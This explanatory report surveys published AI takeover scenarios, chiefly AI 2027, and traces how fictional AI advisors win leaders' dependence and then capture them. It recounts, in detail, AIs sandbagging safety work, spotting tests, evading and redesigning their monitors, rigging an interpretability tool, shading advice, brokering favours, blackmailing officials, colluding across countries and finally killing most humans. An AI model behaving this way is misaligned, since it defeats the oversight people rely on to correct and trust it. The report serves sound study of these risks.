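# How published AI takeover scenarios depict leaders coming to depend on AI advisors

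## What are these scenarios, and what does it mean for an AI to capture a leader?

An AI takeover scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence could gain power that people now hold. In many older examples, a machine escapes the laboratory and then defeats its makers. In several scenarios published since January 2025, the AI's role as an advisor matters more than any escape. Presidents, company heads and officials ask an AI what to do, find its answers good, and gradually lose control of their decisions over months or years.

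Most of these works are scenario forecasts, which are detailed stories of a possible future with dates for events. They are written to make a prediction or an argument concrete. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which follows a race between American and Chinese companies to build machines that outthink people. According to Axios' *First look*, its readers include US Vice President JD Vance, who holds the kind of office it describes.

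### Advice, dependence and capture

An AI advisor is an AI system that a decision-maker consults for information, options or recommendations, whether or not it can act on its own. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended, and the developers may not know they have built one. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a company trains its model to be honest, but its researchers cannot tell whether the model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things the tests can check. The model often tells them what they want to hear, and in a few staged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed at a task.

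A leader depends on an AI when doing without it would mean losing more than the leader will accept. An advisor has captured a leader when the leader keeps the formal power to decide but the advisor's aims determine the decisions.

A hypothetical transport minister must choose the route of a new railway. She consults an AI advisor that has been right more often than her own department, and she accepts its recommendations nine times in ten. She wants cheap tickets, so it recommends the coast, where land costs least. When she decides that the poor inland towns matter more, it recommends an inland route instead. She may be helpless without the advisor, but her aims still determine the route.

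Suppose a second minister has the same office and habit of agreeing, but her advisor has its own reasons for wanting a power line to a certain data centre. The line would run beside the coastal track. When she asks for cheap tickets, the advisor recommends the coast because the land is cheap. When she considers the inland towns instead, it presents flood risks and ground surveys that seem to rule them out, and recommends the coast again. She signs both times. Nobody has threatened her, and she would sincerely say that the decision was hers.

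When the two ministers' aims change, only the first minister's decisions change with them. Someone who only counted how often each minister agreed with her advisor would miss this difference, which makes capture hard to detect from outside.

Dependence and capture can also occur separately. The first minister may well be dependent, but she is not captured. An advisor could also capture a leader who could stop using it tomorrow, by steering a single decision. In the scenarios, though, dependence usually comes first, because a leader who can't manage without an advisor has lost the simplest way of correcting it, which is to switch it off. The aims behind a capture can be the AI's own or those of a person who arranged for the system to secretly serve him.

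### The works

This report relies mainly on six works. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI plotting against them. Later that winter, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a short story about a takeover that lasts two years. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027* in April and has published three more works on the subject since. In the first, a story from October 2025, the head of an AI company quietly takes over using AIs loyal to him. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a distrusted AI writes to the political leaders of several dozen countries and offers its help. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out how the group thinks governments should avoid these outcomes.

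| Work | Date | Leaders who come to depend on AI | Does the AI have hostile aims? | Forecast, warning or recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment* | January 2025 | Governments and institutions in general | Not required | Warning, in the form of an argument |
| Clymer, two-year takeover story | 2025 | Managers at the company that built the AI, and officials | Yes | Warning; he says it is not a prediction |
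| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The US President, officials and company executives | Yes in one ending, no in the other | Forecast |
| AI Futures Project, CEO-takeover story | October 2025 | Officials who use AIs loyal to a company head | None of its own; it serves one man | Warning about a possibility |
| AI Futures Project, rival-AIs scenario | Early 2026 | China's leadership and over a dozen other governments | Yes for two AIs, no for a third | Exploration of a changed premise |
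| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | July 2026 | No single leader; whole societies use AI assistants | No, if the plan works | Recommendation |

The last column affects how a reader should judge each work. A warning can be useful even if its events never happen, as long as they are plausible enough to guard against, whereas a forecast can be scored for accuracy. In the notes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland deny mixing prediction with advice in order to bring the events about: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" *AI 2040*, by contrast, describes what the group wants governments to do. The group gives that plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

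The advisor plot is older than any work in the table. "A Friendly Face", a story that a group at the eighth AI Safety Camp wrote and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, features Friendlyface, an assistant built mainly to give advice. The company MegaAI trains it with three automated judges, which rate each decision on whether it is lawful, whether it is good for the user's health, and whether the user will later be glad of it. Friendlyface asks permission before it acts and urges people to spend time with their families. The safety team gets four weeks to prove that Friendlyface is deceptive. The team fails, and MegaAI launches the assistant.

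The story depicts a fairly pure form of dependence. At a retreat where the managers have left their devices behind, the finance chief complains that the assistant now writes her emails and that she sends them without always knowing why. The chief executive points to the revenues, and the technology chief replies that people depend on electricity too. A year after launch, the board members are figureheads who take suggestions that read like commands, and the finance chief has resigned to look for work in which she can decide something. The writers never reveal Friendlyface's goals, and they offer the story as an illustration, not a prediction. They lengthened the boardroom scene after a comment from Kokotajlo, which links it directly to the later works.

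### *AI 2027*: the premise and how its authors reached it

OpenBrain is a fictional American company, invented to avoid singling out a real one. It focuses on building AIs that speed up AI research, with each generation helping to build the next. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has fewer chips but has state backing, and it narrows the gap when Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. In September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a misaligned system that is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's safety researchers describe evidence of the misalignment in a memo, which someone leaks to the press. In the uproar, the government tightens its control of the company through an Oversight Committee of officials and executives. The committee must then vote on whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent close behind, and the scenario's two endings follow from that decision. In the race ending,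 the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests while advising the US government. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and OpenBrain builds a line of aligned systems instead.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario forwards from the present, one period at a time, repeatedly asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. They say they were not aiming at any particular outcome. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the second ending was harder to write because this time they were aiming at a particular outcome, and from a bad starting position.

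The AI Futures Project's website says *AI 2027* was informed by trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. Trends in computing power and test scores give some indication of when a system like Agent-4 might exist. No trend shows how a president would treat an advisor cleverer than his whole staff, because no president has had one. *AI 2027* relies for that on judgement and on the wargames, also called tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs and work through a crisis move by move. Kokotajlo gives these exercises some weight. Commenting on the rival-AIs scenario for the AI Futures Project, he writes that the run of upheavals ending in a grand treaty struck him as a bit too fast and too optimistic, but that he takes it seriously because such things happen often enough in the exercises. The exercises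 are some evidence, but they show what people who attend such sessions do when they imagine themselves in office, which may or may not be what a cabinet would do.

At the point where its endings diverge, *AI 2027* compares forecasting the strategy of vastly superhuman systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland think a misaligned AI would probably stay in its data centre, because escaping would do it more harm than good if somebody eventually noticed. They also list reasons they could be wrong, including that escaped copies would no longer need human approval for anything. They find it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming at all, and plausible that it would care about human welfare to some extent.

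The first of those guesses is important here because an AI that stays put has to work through the people around it. If the guess is wrong, advising leaders is only one of several routes it could take. Kokotajlo has since conceded part of the point. He now calls it a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when the humans shut it down in the slowdown ending. The AI Futures Project published the rival-AIs scenario partly to see what would happen if Agent-4 resisted. In that scenario it escapes but still ends up advising governments, because they have the computers and the weapons.

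### The dates

The title *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. When the scenario was published, 2027 was roughly the year its authors thought artificial general intelligence was most likely to arrive. Their median forecasts, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland first explained the difference in a footnote and later moved the explanation to the foreword to make their views clearer.

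By July 2026, the projected dates were a little later than those in the story. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments step in. The gaps between these dates don't measure a single delay, because general intelligence, automated research and superintelligence are different milestones. Still, the story is now perhaps a year or two ahead of its lead author's expectations, and his newer date falls within the team's original range.

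The slippage in dates matters little to the advisor plot if the AI Futures Project is right that the course of such a scenario depends more on how fast AI improves once it takes over its own research than on the year this begins. A leader who has three months to find out whether an advisor deserves trust is badly placed in either 2027 or 2035, but slower improvement would give that leader more time.

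### Official and European scenario sets

Governments and policy institutes also write scenarios, mostly to test plans against, and the advisor plot appears more or less in full in some of them, so it is not just a preoccupation of one small group of forecasters.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for British policymakers, without assigning probabilities or including anything the UK government might do in response. The most extreme, "Take-Off", shares several elements with *AI 2027*, including an arms race with China, a leading system that hides its goals, and a leaked memo. In "Take-Off", the memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. People nominally sign off on strategic decisions, but they "almost always rubber-stamp AI recommendations they struggle to fully understand", which gives the system more room to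 pursue its own ends. The Government Office for Science lists "persuading powerful humans" among the harms that might follow by 2040. The scenario therefore depicts dependence on a misaligned AI, but it doesn't show a minister or president losing control of a decision, and it mentions persuasion only in that phrase.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is a European set of five scenarios with two endings each. In "Take-off", the leading American company relies on an AI system named Pantheon, which tailors its arguments to the listener. For example, it gives a sceptical mathematician a proof built around his favourite technique. The chief executive starts to consult Pantheon on strategy, and his colleagues wonder who is in charge. When the US President asks him to release Pantheon to the public, he resists. "But then Pantheon convinces him." By 2030, leaders everywhere mostly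 approve what AIs recommend, because they have learned that overruling them is nearly always a mistake.

Both endings start from this dependence. In one, the AIs keep acting broadly in line with human welfare, though less and less under human direction, and people grow rich and reflective. In the other, most of the AIs were misaligned all along, and they manipulate key decision-makers or replace them, in some cases by assassination. The Centre for Future Generations does not claim to predict either ending. Leaders behave the same way in both until the endings diverge, and they cannot tell from the advice which one they are in.

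## How does the AI in AI 2027 become indispensable?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an AI gains control of the American government mostly by being useful. At each stage it supplies something people badly want, they give it another job or permission, and one of their ways of checking on it stops working. The sequence runs from September 2027 to mid-2030, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026.

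### Agent-4 runs the research and the security

By the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's human researchers have little left to contribute. When one of them proposes an experiment, the company's AIs often reply that they tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. Agent-4 arrives in September, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human thinking speed, so each copy does roughly a year's thinking every week. The staff begin to talk about what Agent-4 thinks and what Agent-4 did, as if it were a colleague. AI 2027 compares the staff to a board of directors, formally in charge of a business but barely able to follow its daily work.

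Agent-4 also handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Chinese spies have already stolen one model, and Agent-4 is a better hacker than any human, so it is an obvious choice. Some copies watch the network for suspicious traffic, while others attack it to find weak points for the rest to patch. This means the AI that OpenBrain most needs to monitor also protects the network its staff would use to discuss any suspicions about that AI.

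Suspicions of Agent-4 would be justified. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where the company could check the answers. This training left Agent-4 liking success and research progress, and obeying OpenBrain's rules only as far as it must, much as a profit-minded chief executive obeys regulations. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it is trying to "capture" OpenBrain, as a corporation might capture its regulator. Agent-4 does most of its work as instructed, because the humans would notice if it stopped being useful. But it deliberately does badly on the small part of safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make the next model, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

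The main remaining check on Agent-4 is Agent-3, an older and weaker model. Agent-3 reads every line of code that Agent-4 writes, but it can't follow most of the thinking behind the code, because Agent-4 reasons in an internal language Agent-3 can't understand. Computing power also limits the monitoring. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring, and inspecting one of Agent-4's computations takes a tenth as much computing power as the computation itself. The monitors can therefore inspect about one computation in ten. The tests Agent-3 gives Agent-4 are also shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 can tell when it is being tested and behaves well.

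Even so, Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety tasks when it adds random noise to them. Noise ought to make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that the undisturbed copies were deliberately doing the work badly. Agent-4 had foreseen this kind of test and had also underperformed on some unrelated tasks, hoping that the testers would use those for comparison, but it guessed the wrong ones. Probes that work loosely like brain scans also indicate that copies of Agent-4 think about deception and takeover when their work gives them no reason to.

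This evidence is inconclusive because the probes also give false alarms. The safety team describes the pattern in the memo that later leaks, and asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. By then, Agent-4 does nearly all the research and guards the network, and DeepCent is two months behind.

When Kokotajlo and colleagues posted the scenario on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why Agent-4 lets the investigation run its course, since it can read the company's traffic and would know that people had caught it. One of the writers called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but much weaker at office politics, and that an early escape would have been extremely risky. He added that if Agent-4 could talk its way out of trouble, the result would be the scenario's race ending. If the objection is right, it makes the slowdown ending less plausible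 but leaves the race ending more or less intact.

### The committee votes to continue

After the leak, the White House sets up the Oversight Committee. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but decides against it after employees protest.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against them. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that a pause would end the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

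The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If two members had switched sides, the vote would have gone the other way, as it does at the start of the slowdown ending.

The six who vote to continue depend on Agent-4, but it doesn't yet control their decisions. They have heard the case against it from people who understand the evidence, and Agent-4 takes no part in the debate. They keep it because they think losing the race to China would be worse than the risk. Kokotajlo expects something similar from real companies. In a 2025 podcast with 80,000 Hours, he said that most people at the AI companies are in effect aiming for the race ending, because they don't think alignment is hard and expect to fix problems as they arise. This is his impression as a former OpenAI employee, and he cites no survey for it.

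OpenBrain then makes some quick fixes. It edits the Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique. The warning signs go away, which could mean that Agent-4 has changed or that it has learned what sets off the alarms. The company's leaders are easily convinced that they have dealt with the risk, but Agent-4 has only become more careful. They can no longer learn much from the absence of warning signs, because they trained Agent-4 until the signs disappeared.

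About ten safety researchers keep trying to solve the problem. They have many copies of Agent-3 to help, but they can't rely on Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. Meanwhile, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are working out how to give Agent-5 the goals that Agent-4 wants. Agent-4 can do much of this research openly, because the techniques for making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 are much the same as those for making it loyal to the Spec. When the humans ask for an explanation, Agent-4 pretends that the work is too complicated for them and then explains it in a needlessly confusing way. Some of the work really is too complicated for them, so the excuse is hard to reject. The researchers write more urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones.

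### Agent-5 manages its own oversight

Agent-5's only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027, after some debate about whether it can be controlled.

OpenBrain still assigns its older models to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a stupider AI. Most of the monitoring therefore falls to Agent-2, which is far too weak for the job. OpenBrain could in principle use the methods that produced Agent-5 to build a cheap, improved Agent-3, but Agent-3 doesn't understand those methods, and having Agent-4 or Agent-5 build it would defeat the purpose. Agent-4 might understand what Agent-5 is doing, but the two are colluding. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system. Humans can still read all the code,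 because Agent-5 thinks feeding them a fake version would be too risky, but they can no longer understand it.

Agent-5 then uses its access to the company's internal messages and emails to learn how the committee makes each decision and what worries its members. It knows what evidence would make the committee abruptly halt development, and it makes sure that none appears. It also knows what would persuade the members to give it more responsibility, and it produces that quickly and with polish.

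In the footnotes to *AI 2027*, Agent-5 builds a tool that is supposed to read an AI's thoughts from its internal activity. The tool gives accurate results in every test case, but it falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Testing the tool therefore makes people trust it more, and anyone who suspects a trick has no failed test to point to. In the scenario, such people sound like conspiracy theorists.

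Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think persuading the committee would be especially hard. Its members decided weeks ago that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is still only a few months behind. Agent-5 only needs to confirm what they already believe and show them what it could do with more autonomy, so its copies build prototypes. It could run power plants and data centres more efficiently, invent profitable products, lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf and help the military win the arms race, partly through untraceable cyberattacks. The committee is delighted and gives it more autonomy in all these areas. The members leave the monitoring system in place, so they still nominally have a safeguard.

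Meanwhile, China's leader offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears that the American AI could bring down his government, and his own safety researchers have frightened him with a case that the AIs are misaligned. Most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President he shouldn't stop when he is winning, and he agrees.

The President's quick refusal of a treaty in the race ending deserves some scepticism. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in probably most of the wargames behind the scenario there is strong demand for a deal, and that the obstacle is each side's fear that the other will cheat. The President gives up before he reaches that problem.

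### Washington gets access

In August 2027, the President had been uneasy about AI. Like most politicians, he was used to people who flattered him and later betrayed him, and he wondered whether the AIs might be doing the same. OpenBrain, the company that built them, told him that it had tested them extensively and that they were fully obedient.

In December, OpenBrain gives Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress direct access to Agent-5. They talk to it over video, where it appears as a charismatic virtual person. It works like the best employee anyone has ever had, but a hundred times faster, and it is better company than any human. Almost everyone with access uses it for hours every day. The officials come to depend on it emotionally as well as for their work, and AI 2027 compares losing it to working without a laptop and being abandoned by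 a best friend at the same time.

Leaders also give Agent-5 their secrets. For classified work, the government runs separate groups of Agent-5 copies on highly secure computers and specially trains the copies to keep what they learn to themselves. But Agent-5 has built hidden loopholes into this arrangement, so a copy that learns something important can secretly pass it to the others. Within a few months, Agent-5 will know everything of consequence that happens in OpenBrain and the US government, while barriers between government offices still limit what the humans know.

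Some officials in AI 2027 refuse to use Agent-5. People call them luddites if they object on principle and dinosaurs if they simply can't be bothered. Agent-5 never joins in and is always gracious. It doesn't need to punish them, because rivals who use it outperform them and win. AI 2027 covers this in one footnote, without examples, but it matters a great deal to the plot because competition removes the people best placed to notice that something was wrong and leaves mostly officials who took the AI's advice.

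### Shaded advice and traded favours

Agent-5 now begins to use its position, for example by playing down the arguments for actions that would harm its interests. It can do this without saying anything false. An official who asks for the case for and against a policy gets both, but one side is a little weaker than it should be, and she would need another advisor as good as Agent-5 to notice.

The other method is to trade favours. Agent-5 might tell one politician that a certain senator could support their agenda if they worked with her on a project that interests her. A human lobbyist can do this too, but Agent-5 advises people on both sides of the bargain. Suppose one senator wants a new bridge in her state, and another has influence over permits for data centres. Agent-5 knows what each wants and would give up, so it can suggest a deal to both in which the bridge and the permits go through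 together. Both senators are pleased, and nobody has broken the law. Agent-5 gets its data centres, and neither senator has any reason to think it suggested the deal for that purpose. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

The arrangement looks excellent to the officials in AI 2027. Their AIs explain complicated issues better than any person could, and find ways to achieve the officials' goals better than the officials can themselves. It is harder for the officials to tell whether they are still choosing those goals.

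### Why Agent-5 does not attempt a coup

By this stage Agent-5 could plausibly seize power openly. The country is disrupted enough that Agent-5 could escalate a crisis and use it as a pretext. It decides against this because the humans could probably still shut it down.

A footnote in *AI 2027* explains that Agent-5 waits because it cares much more about reliability than speed. It ultimately wants the resources of space, and would lose only a tiny fraction of them by starting a few years later. It could lose everything in a failed coup, because humans still have nuclear weapons and more physical power than it does, and they might stop it for good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Agent-5 would lose one billionth of its potential gains by waiting, while a coup has a 1% chance of failing permanently. The expected loss from the coup is then ten million times as large as the loss from waiting.

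That calculation leaves out the risk that somebody catches Agent-5 while it waits. The LessWrong reader who questioned Agent-4's passivity made a similar point, that doing nothing was risky for Agent-4 too, which was fair given how close the committee's vote was. Agent-5 is safer because each month it knows more about the people who might stop it, and they find it harder to manage without it. Waiting makes sense in that position, though it would make less sense if the AI's users were getting better at checking its work.

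Agent-5 mostly follows the rules. It might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. This leaves investigators very little to find.

In AI 2027, the holidays at the end of 2027 are a happy time. The economy is booming, politics has become friendlier and less partisan, and every phone has wonderful new apps. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. It is only about two months after the committee's vote, and people see no sign that a deadline has passed.

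### What happens to the critics

A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power. They are right, but their evidence is circumstantial. Earlier critics predicted AI-enabled bioweapons, massive disinformation and stock market crashes. None of these happened, so the public assumes the new critics are wrong too, even though they are warning about a different danger.

In AI 2027, people no longer take the AI safety community seriously by 2028. Some members admit they were wrong, while others repeat the same arguments, which sound more conspiratorial each time. Even suspicious people often become less so after a long conversation with Agent-5, because it is so lovable and wise.

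*AI 2027* includes a short imaginary argument between a critic and a defender. The defender finds the safety cases, the structured arguments that the system is safe enough to use, fairly convincing, and notes that nothing bad has happened. The critic objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, that they aren't proofs, and that some of their assumptions seem subtly flawed. The defender agrees that they aren't proofs, but says the assumptions look fine to him and accuses the critic of refusing to admit a mistake. The critic can't point to a concrete failure because Agent-5 has made sure there isn't one.

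One of OpenBrain's safety cases, presented before it releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, correctly shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors. This addresses whether criminals could misuse Agent-5 but not what Agent-5's own goals are. A system that wanted to run the world would also have good reason to turn terrorists away. People who confuse the two questions will take a sound argument about misuse as reassurance that Agent-5 is safe in other ways too.

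### From advice to ceremony

In AI 2027, Agent-5 is far more capable than the best humans in every field by mid-2028. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Older models still nominally monitor it, though it has completely subverted the monitoring. People are losing their jobs, but the copies of Agent-5 in government manage the change so well that workers are happy to be replaced. Politicians who take its advice become unusually generous to those who have lost out, so the public has real benefits to weigh against any doubts.

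The military is the last major institution to give up its reservations. Agent-5 tells American commanders that China is using DeepCent's AI to build terrifying new weapons, including drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises them weapons that can resist anything China produces within a few months. It has also been the best strategist in every wargame and simulation they have run. The generals are uncomfortable taking humans out of the loop, but they do it given the threat from China and Agent-5's record.

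In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument. DeepCent's model is also misaligned, and it recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it could. The two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. Each government learns how threatening the other is from an AI advisor that benefits from the threat. In the 80,000 Hours retelling, the AIs deliberately stoke the arms race because frightened governments give them more autonomy.

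The arms race also leads to rapid industrial growth. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI does the planning and the usual regulations don't apply. Displaced workers move there for high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of building each factory. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The robots remove Agent-5's reason for avoiding a coup, which was that humans had more physical power.

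In 2029 the two governments make peace. Their AIs propose that both countries replace them with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which would want both countries to flourish. America ceremonially retires Agent-5 under international monitoring, and China does the same with its own system. The inspectors can confirm the replacement, but the treaty is a bargain between two misaligned AIs, which designed Consensus-1 and passed their goals on to it.

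After this, people understand that they are obsolete and that the AIs could easily overpower them. Many live on a generous basic income. Others act out their old jobs, with "leaders still leading, managers still managing", in what Kokotajlo and colleagues call a charade. Leaders still have the formal power to decide, and Consensus-1 still asks for permission as a formality. People trust it more with every week that passes without a betrayal. It waits unusually long because it cares so much about certainty, and to most people alignment seems to have been solved.

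In early 2030, Consensus-1 asks to expand its factories into areas where people live and easily gets permission. A few months later, the remaining humans are in its way, and it kills almost all of them with biological weapons. The AI Futures Project later summarized *AI 2027* as predicting either extinction, as in this ending, or an irreversible concentration of power.

### The assumptions about trust

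The race ending depends on several assumptions about how people come to trust an advisor and what happens once they do:

- People who see an AI do well at one kind of work, such as research, will trust it with other kinds, such as security and political advice.
- They will treat a long period without disaster as evidence that the AI is safe, even if a misaligned AI would also behave well during that period.
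- When a warning sign disappears after a quick fix, decision-makers will believe that they have solved the problem.
- Officials will accept evidence about an AI's safety that the AI itself helped to produce, because nobody else can produce it or check it.
- Fear of a rival will outweigh distrust of the AI whenever leaders have to choose between them.
- The AI's advice will be so much better than human advice that leaders who refuse it will lose to leaders who take it.
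- No leader will keep an independent source of advice good enough to reveal that the AI is shading its own.
- False alarms about some dangers of AI will make people less willing to believe warnings about others.

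## What if the AI advisor is loyal to the people who control it?

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American leaders rely on AI advice about as much as in the race ending, but their advisor has no hidden aims, while China's leaders have a misaligned one. Kokotajlo and colleagues follow both advisors through the same months and negotiations, so readers can compare what each group of leaders sees.

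### How OpenBrain builds an advisor it can trust

After the Oversight Committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate. The copies have to message each other in English, and the safety team searches those messages for lies. Several dozen outside researchers join the team, which isolates saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks each one the same detailed questions about its research. The copies can no longer agree on a story, so their lies contradict each other. The team learns that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's thoughts and had hidden the method so that it could make its successor loyal to itself, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

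The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, so researchers would notice any serious plotting. It is still misaligned, and it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Researchers use Safer-1 to find out which training methods produce the goals they want, and by January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and still reasons readably. Safer-3 is more capable, and people can't follow its reasoning, but Safer-2 can. Safer-4 arrives in April and is much smarter than the best humans in every field.

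People can check the first two models themselves, but after that they have to trust AIs to check other AIs. For Safer-4, AIs write most of the tests and most of the safety case. The safety team knows that if it has made a mistake, it won't find out until too late. Some people beg for more time but don't get it because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, though Kokotajlo and colleagues call the technical assumptions behind this ending optimistic.

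### The President chooses from a list

By February 2028 OpenBrain's chief executive runs most of his decisions by Safer-3, and the President consults it on foreign policy. When they ask it for a way forward, it sets out three strategies:

- The United States could do nothing. If it kept its AIs shut away while China improved and deployed its own, China would gain an overwhelming advantage.
- It could race hard, until it was strong enough to crush China militarily or undermine it from within. China might see this coming and go to war, possibly with nuclear weapons.
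- It could make a deal that gave each side most of what it wanted, lowered the risk of war and bought some time.

The President talks to his advisors and the committee, and chooses to race. He thinks China might not fight, and that if it does, he can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear.

Safer-3 hasn't captured the leader it advises. He wants to beat China, Safer-3 tells him how he might do it and what could go wrong, and he takes the gamble. But he couldn't tell from its list of options that he hasn't been captured. In December, diplomats had debated a pause in AI development, a joint international project and an international regulator. Safer-3 seems to group all of these as "a deal", and it describes the cautious option as doing nothing and getting outraced by China. An honest advisor might summarize the options this way to save him time, but so might an advisor that wanted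 an arms race. In Beijing, DeepCent-1 is making similar arguments, and its own makers suspect it is misaligned. Both countries go on to build robot factories in special economic zones, much as they do in the race ending.

### Two advisors at one summit

DeepCent knew what had happened with Agent-4 and suspected its own model of the same fault. It couldn't slow down without falling further behind, so it needed a quick fix that would reduce performance only slightly. Hundreds of experts claimed to have one. China's leaders ordered the company to go ahead, and it picked a method that everyone present thought would work.

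Even so, neither the company nor the leadership fully trusts its AIs at first. The next model, DeepCent-2, wins their trust while working in the military and advising the government, which gives it time to prove its worth and produce "mountains of convincing evidence" that it is trustworthy.

When the two countries hold a summit in June 2028, some American delegates wear earpieces connected to Safer-4, and the Chinese have laptops connected to DeepCent-2. The humans follow the formalities while the AIs steer the negotiations on both sides.

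Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats pass this on and offer to prove it if the Chinese give them the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The Chinese suspect a ruse, which is reasonable because someone trying to steal the model would make the same request. The Americans then offer a set of tests that the Chinese can run in their own data centres. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centres, but the talks make no further progress. The warning is true, but China's leaders have reason to doubt it because a rival might well have told them the same thing if it were false.

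In July DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without its leaders' knowledge. It admits, in a way it can later deny, that it does not care about China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. They agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. They also draft a public peace treaty and plan to jointly design an AI, Consensus-1, that will enforce both agreements. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty. Each AI makes a compelling case for the treaty to its own government, and both governments accept. China's leaders do not learn what they agreed to until about 2030, when their AIs sabotage the suppression of pro-democracy protests and help to remove them in a bloodless coup.

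*AI 2027* has two endings, one leading to human extinction and the other to the settlement of the solar system. An American president would find it hard to tell from his own experience which one he was in. In both, his AI advisor recommends a treaty that replaces each country's AIs with Consensus-1. The AI also manages the loss of jobs so well that few people mind, which *AI 2027* describes in nearly the same words each time.

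The President could look for the difference in how OpenBrain built the advisor. In the slowdown ending, people read the thoughts of Safer-1 and Safer-2, and outside experts argued about the findings. In the race ending, OpenBrain retrained Agent-4 until the alarms stopped. A president could ask about that history, but he would need someone other than the advisor to answer.

### Loyalty to the committee and loyalty to the public

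In this ending, Safer-4 answers to the Oversight Committee, which by now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. In May 2028 the public gets a smaller version that has been instructed to improve how people feel about AI. By 2029 most people depend on a superintelligent advisor on their phones that is loyal to the people who control it. It does its best to answer questions about their life plans honestly, "except on certain topics". The main system's skill at public relations also quiets much of the dissent.

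Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee eventually gives up its power. Some members might insist on it, or alert Congress if their colleagues plotted against democracy. Others might fear that if they shared power, superintelligent investigators would discover what they had done on their way to power. Their AI advisor could also find them a way to keep power that was non-violent, very unlikely to fail and perhaps even democratic in appearance.

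### The chief executive who takes over

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition built into an AI to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. In the slowdown ending, a few powerful people consider arranging one but decide against it. Some have scruples, and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The safety team can also read the AIs' thoughts, so it would probably notice a hidden loyalty. Alex Kastner's story *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which the AI Futures Project published in October 2025, follows a chief executive who does arrange a secret loyalty.

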